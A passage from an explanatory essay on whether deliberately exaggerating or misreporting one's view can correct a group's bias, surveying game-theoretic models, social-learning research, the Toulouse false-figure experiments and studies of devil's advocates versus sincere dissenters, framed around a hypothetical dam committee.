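Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out the general case in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*. When everyone has a different target, all the players except at most one go to the edge of the scale. If one player stays inside it, the mean equals that player's target. For example, if two speakers believe 20 and 40, the first says 0, the second says 80, and the mean is 40, which is what the speaker nearer the middle of the scale wanted. Players can reach this outcome without knowing each other's beliefs, by taking turns and responding to the latest figures,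 as people in a long public argument more or less do.

The other members can cancel out one person's attempt to shift the mean. If four people believe the answer is 40 and notice that the fifth is inflating her figure, they can each say 25. If she then goes all the way up to 100, the mean will still be 40. The group has the same estimate it would have had without her, but none of the five individual figures is reliable.

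The example assumes that nobody learns from anyone else, checks the figures afterwards or minds misreporting. Real committees are better than that, but many institutions average numbers from people with a stake in the result. Li and colleagues mention reviews of academic papers, students' ratings of teachers and expert assessments of engineering risk. They also note that some users of the mean, such as skating competitions, try to reduce the problem by discarding the most extreme scores.

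### Why the median rewards honesty

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the rules of a certain kind under which nobody gains by lying. He assumed that each person has one favourite outcome and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. His simplest rule is to take the median of the favourites. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021), a survey of work on where to put a shared building, explains that this works because you can move the median only by reporting a figure on the opposite side of it from your favourite, which moves it further from you.

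Suppose five people believe 10, 30, 40, 60 and 90. The one who believes 60 wants the median to be higher than 40. Raising her figure to 100 does nothing, because she was already above the middle. She can change the median only by giving a figure below 40, which lowers it. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), Moulin's result covers coalitions as well as individuals, so people who lie together do no better. This is why the three people in the table who said 90 together were worse off than if they had told the truth.

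A group that takes the median therefore gives Ruth no reason to say 1%, but it also gives her no influence, since her committee's median is 50% whatever she says. Honest reporting does not correct a bias that most members share. If nine people got their figure from the same newspaper story, someone has to change their minds, and they have to be willing to believe her.

### Listeners who expect exaggeration

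Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what happens when a better-informed speaker wants listeners to reach a different conclusion from the one the evidence supports, and the listeners know it. They showed that the speaker then reports, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose the true value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the speaker wants listeners to settle 10 points above it. If he adds 10 to the true figure, they will learn to subtract 10, so he will add 20, and they will learn to subtract 20, until they can learn nothing from exact figures. He can still credibly choose between two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", which lead listeners to guess 15 and 65. If the true value is 30, he wants them at 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he has no reason to prefer either message. For any lower value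 he prefers to say "below", and for any higher one "above". Listeners can therefore believe him, but they learn only which of the two ranges the value is in. If he wanted them only 2 points too high, he could credibly use five ranges, and if he wanted them 25 or more points too high, they would learn nothing from him.

The model fits some counterweighters better than others. Ruth's neighbours trust her, so they won't discount her 1% until they work out what she is doing. In the mathematical model in *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), the less weight listeners give a speaker's message, the more the speaker has to overstate it to have the same effect. If listeners respond to overstatement by giving the message still less weight, the speaker has a reason to exaggerate further, even though both sides are reacting reasonably.

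### Dividing the work

The calculations so far favour honest reporting, but they are based on a fixed body of evidence. The best theoretical case for deliberate contrarians applies to groups that are still looking for evidence.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment by Lavoisier then reversed the figures. If every chemist had followed the evidence perfectly, they would all have worked on phlogiston in the morning and on Lavoisier's theory in the afternoon. A ruler in charge of chemistry would want some of them to be less clear-headed. Kitcher was also grateful to Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston for longer than was probably reasonable, and to Alexander du Toit,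 who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent.

Kitcher modeled this problem mathematically. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can either take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them, and if only model building could have worked, nobody finds the structure. In one version, a method's chance of success rises quickly with the first few chemists who use it and then levels off.

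Suppose there are a hundred chemists, the maximum chance of success is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models, and n chemists working on a method achieve a share 1 − e^(−n/10) of its maximum. If everyone works on X-rays, the chance of success is 60%. If about 53 work on X-rays and 47 on models, it is 89%, because the last few dozen people on X-rays were adding almost nothing there.

Chemists can produce something like this split without being public-spirited. Kitcher supposed that they care only about a prize, and that everyone using the winning method has an equal chance of it. They will leave X-rays when the crowd there makes each person's chance of the prize too small. With the figures above, they settle at 68 on X-rays and 32 on models, and the group's chance of success is only slightly below the best possible. This can fail if a method needs many workers to make progress, because a chemist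 who switches to it alone gains nothing. Kitcher thought laboratory heads could solve that by moving a whole team at once.

This is a good argument for working on an unpopular idea, but a much weaker one for overstating the case for it. The division of labour works just as well if every chemist in the story says openly that X-rays are the better bet. Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it, as Barnett did in the case of Holly and the two drugs. Kitcher does allow that a community may sometimes need people who believe the inferior theory, presumably because few people can spend years on something they think is false.

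Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher, argued in 2010 that a community needs diversity that eventually ends. In his model, scientists test rival methods and learn from their colleagues' results, and early bad luck can make all of them abandon the better method. Limiting who sees whose results prevents this by delaying agreement. Giving the scientists extreme starting opinions also works, because those opinions take a lot of evidence to shift. But when Zollman combined the two, the scientists disagreed indefinitely and never settled on the truth.

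*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) tested the idea on groups of AI models by comparing continuous debate with temporary dissent. The results with GPT-4o mini matched Zollman's principle. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, temporary dissent helped only when it changed the models' underlying assessments as well as what they said.

Unlike Ruth, Zollman's stubborn scientists believe what they argue and report their results accurately. Ruth's position depends on her neighbours' figures, so new results give her less reason to drop it, and she may keep disagreeing after it has stopped being useful.

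### Paying people to be unpopular

Economists have studied a related question about choices made in sequence. In one example, diners choose between two restaurants, one better than the other. Each diner has a private hint that is right two times in three, and can see where earlier diners went but not their hints. Once earlier choices clearly favor one restaurant, the next diner goes there even if her own hint favors the other. Later diners therefore learn nothing from her choice, and they follow too. Two hints for the same restaurant give odds of four to one that it is the better one, so the group's confidence never rises above 80%. Even after a million diners, the crowd may have settled on the worse restaurant.

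Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues (2014), in *Congested Observational Learning*, added a queue in which each person makes a restaurant slightly less attractive. As the queue grows, some diner becomes nearly indifferent between the restaurants, so her hint decides her choice. People behind her can then infer the hint, and learning resumes. If each person in the queue reduces a restaurant's appeal by a tenth of what it is worth to eat at the better place, confidence that one restaurant or the other is better ends above 96%. If the reduction is a hundredth, confidence ends above 99.6% but takes longer to get there.

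A taste for being different works like a queue, because both make the popular option less attractive. But if each new diner lengthens the wait too much, diners alternate between restaurants just to avoid each other, and others again learn nothing from their choices. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (Heinsalu, 2019) found that when people keep choosing the popular option even though they dislike crowds, observers infer that they must have strong evidence for it, and copy them.

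In these models, people get their hints without effort. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (Ivanik and Lukyanov, 2026) studies hints that take effort to get, as when an investment analyst spends time researching a company before recommending it. Without any reward for standing out, analysts soon stop researching and repeat the consensus. The paper adds a reward that is largest for the option nobody has chosen. As more analysts make the same recommendation, the other becomes more attractive, until an analyst is undecided enough for research to be worth the effort.

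In the paper's worked example, each piece of research is right two times in three and costs 0.05, where being right is worth 1. The table gives the reward, on the same scale, for choosing something nobody else has chosen.

| Reward for standing alone | Pieces of research, on average | Final belief is right | Choices are right in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.11 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.12 to 0.45 | 3.6 | 80% | 80% |
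| 0.46 to 0.73 | 7 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.74 to 0.88 | 10.6 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 10.6 | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 10.6 | 94% | 69% |

A moderate reward makes both beliefs and choices more accurate because it gets analysts to do more research. Raising it above about 0.88 adds no research, and some analysts begin recommending what they think is wrong because too many others are recommending what they think is right. These analysts are counterweighters in the full sense, and the harm begins with them.

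Ivanik and Lukyanov also varied how fast popularity changes. In one version, the latest recommendation accounts for four fifths of popularity. The first analyst then shifts popularity so far that no later analyst finds research worthwhile. Recommendations alternate forever, and half of them are wrong, even though everyone can see all past recommendations. A social network where people mainly react to the most recent post may be closer to this version than to the one in the table.

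None of these models requires deception, because everyone knows that the reward exists and allows for it when interpreting other people's choices. Someone who didn't know whether an analyst had been paid to differ would draw the wrong conclusion from her recommendation.

### Contrarians who will oppose anything

The physicist Serge Galam has studied what happens to a population when some of its members are contrarians, who oppose whatever the people around them think. In *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics*, Galam (2026) restates the model he published in 2004. Everyone holds opinion A or B. People form random groups of three, and all the members of each group adopt its majority opinion. Contrarians then switch to the opposite opinion. Everyone reshuffles into new groups, and the process repeats.

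If p is the share holding A and c the share of contrarians, the share holding A after one round is (1 − 2c)(3p² − 2p³) + c. With no contrarians, a 60% majority becomes 65%, then 72%, and eventually everyone. With 10% contrarians, it grows to about 85% and stops, leaving a stable minority. With 20%, it shrinks to 59% after one round and eventually to 50%. When the share of contrarians is between one sixth and five sixths, any starting majority shrinks to an even split. People still change their minds after that, but equal numbers move in each direction.

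In *Sociophysics and the Forming of Public Opinion*, Galam (2008) used the result to explain the American presidential election of 2000, which was close enough for counting errors to matter, and said it had led him to predict more such elections. But many other things can produce a close election, such as parties adjusting their programmes until they have half the votes.

The one-sixth figure holds only if the groups are random and have three members, the conformists always follow the majority, and the contrarians react equally to unanimous and divided groups. Galam's newer paper drops the last condition. If contrarians rebel only when all three members agree, the share needed rises to one third.

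More important, the people in the model have no evidence or reasons for their opinions, so the group ends at fifty-fifty whether a claim is true or false. Too many people who oppose the majority just because it is the majority can make a group useless as a guide to the truth, much as the two speakers who went to 0 and 100 did.

Galam's contrarians also differ from people who stick to one side, whom the 2008 paper calls inflexible. If more than a small share of the group is inflexible, all on the same side, they eventually win over everyone else. Ruth, who would argue that the danger was greater if her neighbours became complacent, is more like a contrarian. Amos would be inflexible if he never listened, and he is the greater danger to the committee if he is wrong.

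### Pulling the rope sideways

All these calculations place opinion on a line and compare pushing one way with pushing the other. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is usually better to push in a direction off the line. *Policy Tug-O-War*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, describes politics as a few ropes stretched across a space with thousands of dimensions. Most people pick a rope and pull, partly to show which team they are on. Hanson recommends pulling the rope sideways, on a question the teams are not fighting over. Few people will resist, and few will have thought about the question, so there is a better chance of finding an improvement. Thousands of people are already pulling along the rope, and you have little reason to think you know better than they do which way it should go.

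On taxes, for instance, he would leave alone the overall rate and the share that the rich pay, and ask instead what to tax. Twelve years later, in *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*, he suggested that a commentator with no stated view on military spending might argue for more navy and less army, and one with no view on how harshly to punish crime might argue for fines in place of prison. By comparison, he wrote, occasionally pulling against one's own side shows independence, but people can read it as an attempt to rearrange the political coalitions, so it may not make the conversation less political. Pulling sideways also has a drawback, because loyalists will suspect a hidden allegiance.

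Buterin's d/acc is a sideways pull because it is about what to build first. On the dam committee, Ruth could propose a water gauge, a cheap repair to the spillway and an evacuation plan. These make sense at both 10% and 50%, and she can argue for them without saying anything she doesn't believe.

But some disputes do have one main dimension. The town must also decide whether to rebuild the dam, and that depends mostly on how likely the dam is to fail. People who pull sideways leave that decision to those still arguing for or against rebuilding. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension accounts for 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. He takes this as a fact about how people form coalitions, not about policy. Even so, a sideways proposal needs votes from people who are divided along that dimension.

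*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) studies a version of the median for choices with several dimensions, where Moulin's guarantee no longer holds. If voters keep reacting to each other's strategic votes, they may eventually ignore every dimension except the most polarized one. However, the paper suggests that strong incentives to misreport will be rare in practice.

It also isn't always clear which proposals pull sideways. Someone who wants harsh sentences will see replacing prison with fines as a way to punish less, and may be right. Ruth's gauge could be a sensible precaution or a way to put off the rebuild for another ten years. Her neighbours will more easily believe it is a precaution if she has told them that she puts the risk at 10%.

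## An experiment that gave groups false figures to offset a known bias

In the earlier example, the fifth member could correct the group's mean by saying 90 because she knew the other four were 10 too low. Most groups also tend to guess too low when they estimate a large number, such as the marbles in a jar or the population of a distant city. A team based mainly in Toulouse used this known bias to test whether false figures on the high side would make real groups more accurate.

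### How low people guess

In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds* (2018), Kao, Berdahl and colleagues asked 812 people in Princeton and Santa Fe to each estimate the number of objects in one of five jars, with a prize for the closest answer. The jars held between 54 and 27,852 objects. Most people guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, so the median was too low for four jars and the mean was too high for four.

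The error also grew regularly with the number of objects. According to the line the researchers fitted to their data, a jar of 659 objects should produce a median estimate of about 560 and a mean of about 730, and a jar of 27,852 a median of roughly half the true number.

Letting people see each other's answers doesn't reliably remove this collective bias. Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2020), in *Enhanced or distorted wisdom of crowds*, describe a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, who asked people the same factual question several times and let them see others' answers between rounds. One question was about the length of the Swiss-Italian border, which is 734 kilometres. The answers moved closer together, but the group's average moved further from the truth. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, explain that people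 move toward the most common values. In a biased crowd those values are wrong, so the group can seem to agree on something false.

Other experimenters found that discussion helped. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile the findings by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They took the mean of the members' answers as the group's answer, and a few wild guesses can pull a mean far off. Groups whose first answers included such guesses did better when some members had more influence than others, as usually happens in discussion, but equal influence worked better when the first answers were evenly spread.

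### Hidden figures in the sequence

In *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017), Jayles, Kim and colleagues secretly added correct answers to the figures people saw. This brought the groups' median closer to the truth, whereas seeing only other people's estimates did not. Their model, fitted to the results, predicted that answers somewhat above the truth would work even better, because they would offset people's tendency to guess low.

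Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, tested the prediction on 180 people, mostly students at the University of Toulouse, in 20 sessions of nine. Everyone estimated 32 quantities, including the marbles in a photograph of a jar, the population of Tokyo, and the number of stars in the Milky Way. For each quantity, they gave a first estimate, saw a figure that the experimenters described as the average of some earlier participants' final answers, and then gave a second estimate. The most accurate people in each session earned €20 and the least accurate €10.

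The figure was the geometric mean of the last one or three final answers in a sequence. The geometric mean of 100 and 10,000, for example, is 1,000, which is ten times the first number and a tenth of the second. Each person's second estimate then joined the sequence and could affect what people in later sessions saw. The experimenters also inserted answers from nonexistent participants, called "virtual influencers". These answers made up 0%, 20% or 43% of a sequence, and the subjects did not know about them.

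To compare errors on such different questions, the researchers measured how many times too high or too low each answer was, so an answer ten times too high was as wrong as one ten times too low. They then divided each error by the typical spread of answers to that question, because an error that would be unusually large for a celebrity's age at death may be ordinary for the number of stars in a galaxy. A score of 0 means the answer was right, and −1 means it was too low by one typical spread.

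They set the false figures at −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 3 on a similar scale. For example, they put the number of cars stolen in France each year at 110,000, so the false figure was about 44,000 at −1, 275,000 at +1, and 1.7 million at +3.

### What people did with the figure

The researchers sorted the responses into five kinds:

| Response | What the person did | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
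| Keeping | Left the first estimate unchanged | about 30% |
| Compromising | Moved part of the way toward the figure | just over 60% |
| Adopting | Took the figure as their own | 1% |
| Overreacting | Moved past the figure | 6% |
| Contradicting | Moved away from the figure | 2% |

People who kept their first estimates gained nothing from the figure, but those estimates were slightly more accurate than the first estimates of people who compromised. The researchers think that people who keep their estimates tend to know more about the question.

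People also became more willing to compromise as the false figures rose. When influencers made up 43% of the sequence, the share who compromised rose from 50% with figures at −2 to 68% with figures at +3. Kao and colleagues had found something similar when they showed 602 people an invented average. Of these, 231 ignored it, and the rest gave more weight to averages above their own estimate than to averages well below it. People seem more suspicious of low figures than of high ones, which makes their estimates easier to raise.

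### Which false figures helped

Before the subjects saw any figure, their median was too low by about 0.72 of a typical spread. Afterwards it was closer to the truth at almost every setting of the false figures, and it improved most when those figures were above the truth. The subjects' individual answers improved too. In sequences without influencers, individual answers improved slightly but the median did not. Raising the share of influencers from 20% to 43% made no significant difference to the median.

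Jayles and colleagues found that the best false figure was higher than +0.72, the mirror image of the bias, because most people move only part of the way toward the figure they are shown. Suppose a typical person thinks that 50,000 cars are stolen each year and gives the figure on the screen a third of the weight. If she sees the true figure of 110,000, she moves to about 65,000. To bring her to 110,000, the screen would have to show about 530,000. Ruth gives the same reason for saying 1% when she wants the committee to end near 10%.

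The best value is only approximate, because Jayles and colleagues had to guess in advance how widely the answers to each question would spread. The real spread was nearly twice what they had expected. On the scale they used for the false figures, the group's bias was therefore probably closer to −1.3 than to −0.72, and its opposite closer to +1.3.

The comparison with true figures is also indirect. This experiment had no influencers who gave the right answer, so the researchers took results for such influencers from their 2017 experiment, which used similar questions. The claim that a false figure can help a group more than the true one therefore depends on comparing two experiments and on a model that fits both.

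False figures that were too low did harm much closer to the truth than ones that were too high. In simulations with the model, low figures made the group's median worse once they were below about −1.2, or a little over a quarter of the true value on a question with an average spread. High figures kept helping until they were about 2,000 times the truth with 43% influencers, and more than a million times with 20%. The median was too low to begin with, so a low figure does harm as soon as it is below what the group already believes, while a high one does harm only if it moves the median further above the truth than it had been below it.

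The upper limits are hard to take literally. The experimenters tested nothing above +3, and the simulated people keep compromising with a figure however extreme it is. In the real data, people whose estimates differed from the figure by a factor of more than a thousand gave very high figures less weight than very low ones, an effect the model leaves out. The finding that high figures were safer than low ones is much better supported than any particular limit. It suggests that a person correcting a group needs to be right about the direction of its error but can be fairly imprecise about the size. However, the researchers judged groups by their median, and a single answer of 1.7 million would distort a mean far more.

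### Correcting the bias without false figures

Anyone who knows the bias well enough to choose a good false figure can also correct the group's answer directly. Kao and colleagues did this by working backwards along their fitted line. If a crowd's median is 560, they report 659, because crowds usually give a median of 560 when the true number is 659. They made two similar corrections, one from the mean and one from all the estimates together. In simulated crowds, each of the three beat each of five standard kinds of average between 58% and 78% of the time. The advantage was smaller when they drew the crowds from real answers, where they needed about 200 earlier estimates to learn the bias well enough.

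This method does not change anyone's own estimate. Participants report what they think, and the person who combines their answers makes the adjustment, which can be public.

Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, tried to improve people's estimates without showing them invented ones. They put 216 German students in groups of 12 and asked 36 questions. Each student gave an estimate, saw between one and 11 of the other members' estimates, and then answered again. The researchers showed either estimates chosen at random, those closest to the group's median, or those closest to a higher target, which they calculated from the median and the usual size of the bias. For a group with a median of 1 million, the target was about 4.6 million.

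The third version improved the group's median much more than the random version did, while choosing estimates near the median worked no better than choosing at random. The researchers also compared the third version with raising everyone's estimate by a formula, as Kao and colleagues might have done. Both methods improved the group's median by about the same amount, but the formula made individual answers worse, probably because it also raised estimates that were already too high.

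Every figure the students saw was an estimate that someone had really given. This is selective emphasis, like Ruth's five minutes on the drainage works. It wasn't fully open, because the researchers told the students that they would see other participants' estimates but didn't say how they had chosen them. Still, it shows that choosing which honest opinions people hear can offset a bias.

Jayles and colleagues point out another advantage of their new method. With their 2020 method, they had to know the right answer before they could set the false figures. The new method needed only the usual relation between a group's median and the truth, which they had estimated from 98 earlier questions. That relation held almost exactly for 18 new questions.

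### Who else knows the bias?

In all these experiments the correction worked because the researchers knew, from questions with known answers, which way the group was wrong and roughly by how much. Nobody else was trying to correct the group at the same time, so the researchers did not risk the overshoot that happens when several people try. They could also check afterwards whether the answers had improved.

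Ruth has some evidence about which way her committee is biased, but her neighbours' newspaper story may be right and her reading of the records wrong. She has no record of how committees like hers have judged other dams and how many of those dams failed. Some fields have such records. Kao and colleagues cite earlier work that corrected known biases in estimates of probabilities and engineering failure rates.

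Unlike the experimenters, Verdon had no agreed answer to compare with the group's opinion, so he could not measure the technology industry's bias on AI risk or know when to stop pushing against it. Asparouhova's history also casts doubt on his view that the industry leaned too far toward caution. If he was wrong about the direction, his posts were the equivalent of showing low figures to people who already guess too low. His followers and opponents were also trying to shift opinion, a complication absent from the experiment.

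The subjects in Toulouse had no reason to distrust the figure on the screen, because they thought it came from people like themselves, and only 2% of answers moved away from it. In an open dispute, people often know who is speaking and which side they are on. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, modelled people who adopt the opposite of what members of a disliked group believe, and found that some of them can end up very far from the truth even if everyone starts out almost exactly right. An exaggerated figure from a disliked group would move such people the wrong way.

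The experiments also left out reasons. People saw a number and adjusted their own, so the results don't show whether a counterweight helps a group find better arguments. The experimenters needed only a number because they already knew the answer. Ruth doesn't, and her neighbours could learn more from what she found in the inspection records than from any figure she gives them.

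## Appointed devil's advocates against real dissenters in small groups

An institution that worries about hearing only one side can appoint someone to argue the other. The Catholic Church did this in 1587 for its inquiries into proposed saints. God's advocate argued for a candidate, and the devil's advocate argued against, for example by claiming that the miracles were fraudulent. Pope John Paul II streamlined the process in 1983 and weakened the office, whose holder now chairs a meeting of theologians and reports on it. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth writes that the Church judged his argument irrelevant, but she suspects that it examined the evidence better because of him. Hitchens believed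 his objections, whereas the devil's advocate had to object to every candidate. Nemeth and others have run experiments to find out how much this difference matters.

### Appointed opposition against none

The earliest evidence came from management research, which mostly asked whether appointed opposition is better than no opposition. In 1969 Richard Mason published a study of dialectical inquiry. In this method, part of a group writes a plan and lists the assumptions behind it. The others write a rival plan based on contrary assumptions, and the two sides debate until they agree which assumptions to keep. In devil's advocacy, the critics criticise the plan but don't have to write another. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these methods in the fifty years after Mason's. Case and field studies favoured dialectical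 inquiry, while laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods of appointed opposition with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Each group studied a business case and recommended what the company should do. Groups using either method made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than the consensus groups did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more eager to keep working together and more willing to accept the decision.

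Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) looked for the reason in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* by comparing each group's work with the average of its members' individual efforts. Groups with appointed opposition did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not, so the critics seem to have helped their groups use what the members already knew. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and made better choices than groups using dialectical inquiry, the other form of opposition.

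Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

So if nobody on the dam committee doubts that the dam is dangerous, the chair has some reason to ask Ruth to argue that it is safe. But any procedure that makes people go through a plan point by point might help, and these studies can't separate that effect of having a devil's advocate from the effect of disagreement. They also don't show whether Ruth, arguing a position she was assigned, would help as much as Amos, who believes the dam is safe.

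### The same words from a role-player and a believer

Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years, and in 1998 she and three graduate students at Berkeley began to test them. They seated four people at a table with partitions between them and let them communicate only by computer. Each person read about a personal injury and chose one of eight ranges of compensation for the victim's pain and suffering, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. The researchers had picked a case in which people choose low awards, and everyone chose less than $150,000.

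Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three, though the researchers had written them all in advance. In one version, all three agreed with the participant. In another, one of them argued for a high award. In the third, that person sent the same arguments, but the participant knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers sorted these by whether they were the participant's own and which side they favoured.

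People who had faced a real dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position than those who had faced a real dissenter. Real dissent also changed people's attitudes more, according to the published summary in Bakadesuyo's *Is “Devil’s Advocate” a bad way to improve decision making?* Nemeth concluded that the appointed critic had led people to defend their first view, the opposite of what the technique is for. They seem to have treated the objections as points to answer, and answering them left them with more reasons for their opinion.

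Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether participants discounted the devil's advocate only because they didn't know what that person really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and one member, who was working for the experimenters, typed objections from a script. Some groups believed that this member was a sincere dissenter. The others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Of these, some didn't know the advocate's own opinion, some knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, and some knew that the advocate believed the arguments. After the discussion, each participant wrote down as many solutions as possible.

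Nemeth says almost everybody had expected the appointed advocate's real opinion to matter, but it made no difference on any measure. An advocate who believed the assigned position, and whose listeners knew this, was no more effective than one who was pretending. Only the sincere dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions.

### Why a known role weakens the signal

Part of the explanation is that an appointed critic would object whatever the facts were. Suppose one of Ruth's neighbours thinks there is a 50% chance that the newspaper exaggerated the danger. He also thinks a committee member who has read the records would defend the dam 60% of the time if the paper had exaggerated, and 20% of the time if it hadn't. If Amos defends the dam of his own accord, the neighbour should raise his estimate to 75%, even before considering Amos's reasons. If the chair has appointed Ruth to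 defend the dam, she will do so in either case, so the neighbour should stay at 50% unless her reasons persuade him.

By this reasoning, listeners should recover the lost information when they learn that the advocate agrees with the assigned position. They did not recover it in the second experiment, so the lost information was not the only cause. Nemeth suggests that a person acting a part doesn't show the courage of someone who stands alone against a group. She also points out that you can't persuade an actor to change position, so you have less reason to engage. Participants may well have treated the exchange as an exercise because the experimenter had arranged it.

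These results are harder to use against counterweighting because the "sincere" dissenter in the second experiment was an accomplice with a script, and in the first the researchers had written the dissenter's messages. So the benefits came from what the listeners believed about the speaker, whether or not it was true. Ruth's neighbours think she means her 1%, and on this evidence she might stimulate their thinking as much as Amos would. If she had announced that she was offsetting their views, she might have lost most of that effect.

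Ruth's position is harder than the experiments suggest, because the accomplice had a prepared script and she has to answer questions. Listeners may also learn that some people take a side to balance a debate. Suppose the neighbour comes to think that half the people who might speak up for the dam are counterweighters who would defend it in any case. Because of what Ruth did, hearing Amos speak should now move the neighbour only from 50% to 57%, instead of to 75%.

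### Groups that had a right answer to find

Having more thoughts or solutions doesn't guarantee a better decision. To find out whether dissent makes groups more accurate, researchers need a question with a right answer that no member can work out alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus devised such a task, called a hidden profile, in 1985. Every member knows some facts in common with the group and a few that nobody else knows, and each member's set of facts favours a wrong option. In their experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but 18% did when the facts were divided in this way.

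Stasser and Titus also expected groups with two opposed camps to do better than groups that agreed from the start. They did no better: 12% of the divided groups chose correctly, against 24% of those that agreed. However, the researchers had tried to create the camps by giving people different facts, and at most 15 of 57 groups ended up with the intended mix of opinions.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked people for their opinions first and formed the groups afterwards. Their subjects were German students who acted as an airline's selection committee, choosing one of four pilots. There were ten facts about each candidate, such as an ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each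 student saw only six facts per candidate. Among those, C had three good points and three bad, while the others had four good and two bad. In trials, 87% of students who saw all the facts preferred C, compared with 11% of those who saw a partial set.

The students studied their facts for 25 minutes, wrote down which pilot they preferred and then handed in all their sheets. The experimenters then formed groups of three. They told each group that its members knew different things and that one candidate was clearly the best, and let them talk until they agreed. Results for 135 groups were:

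| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All had seen every fact | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong pilot | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best pilot | 42 | 62% |

Groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the facts, while groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. One group that agreed compared preferences and chose the pilot everybody liked without mentioning a single fact. The longer discussions brought out more of the scattered facts in C's favour, so a group could choose a pilot whom none of its members had wanted. Members of groups that disagreed also remembered more of what the others had told them.

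These results support Nemeth's view that a dissenter can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. Only 14 of the 74 groups without a supporter of C chose correctly, so the true gain from disagreement alone could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 35 percentage points. The additional gain when the dissenter was right is larger and better established. It came from the student who preferred C keeping C in the discussion, although that student had no better information than the others and couldn't prove alone that C was right.

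The researchers expected groups in which all three members disagreed to do better than groups with a single dissenter. They talked slightly more, but the two kinds of group chose correctly about equally often, 43% and 44% of the time. The experiment didn't vary how extreme anyone's position was, so it doesn't directly test exaggeration. Still, one sincere difference of opinion was enough to produce the benefit, which suggests that Ruth could have started a good discussion with her honest 10%.

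Another experiment, reported in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007), partly confirmed the result. Real disagreement improved decisions in groups without special training. Klocke also trained some groups to share what only one member knew, or to resist their first preferences. The training led these groups to discuss more facts but did not improve their decisions. Klocke also reviewed earlier attempts and listed a procedure based on assigned advocacy among those that had failed to improve decisions on such tasks.

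### Real disagreement with an advocate added

In two German experiments, researchers compared groups with real dissent, appointed dissent, both or neither. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations in groups of three. They tested whether groups would look for information on both sides of a decision or mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. Groups with a real minority searched in a more balanced way, and real disagreement prevented the bias better than a devil's advocate did. The difference seems to have come partly from confidence, since people who are less sure of a choice have more reason to look for what might be wrong with it.

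Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing option. The researchers first asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives, then used the answers to form groups of three who agreed or disagreed. In some groups, one member also played devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, the tendency to stick with a losing option fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

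This second result is more favourable to the appointed role than Nemeth's experiments are. It suggests that an advocate can help a group use a disagreement it already has, perhaps because the role makes it acceptable to criticise. It is harder to say whether the groups made better decisions by persisting less, since continuing with a losing investment is sometimes the right choice, for example when the loss was bad luck.

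### How much the experiments can bear

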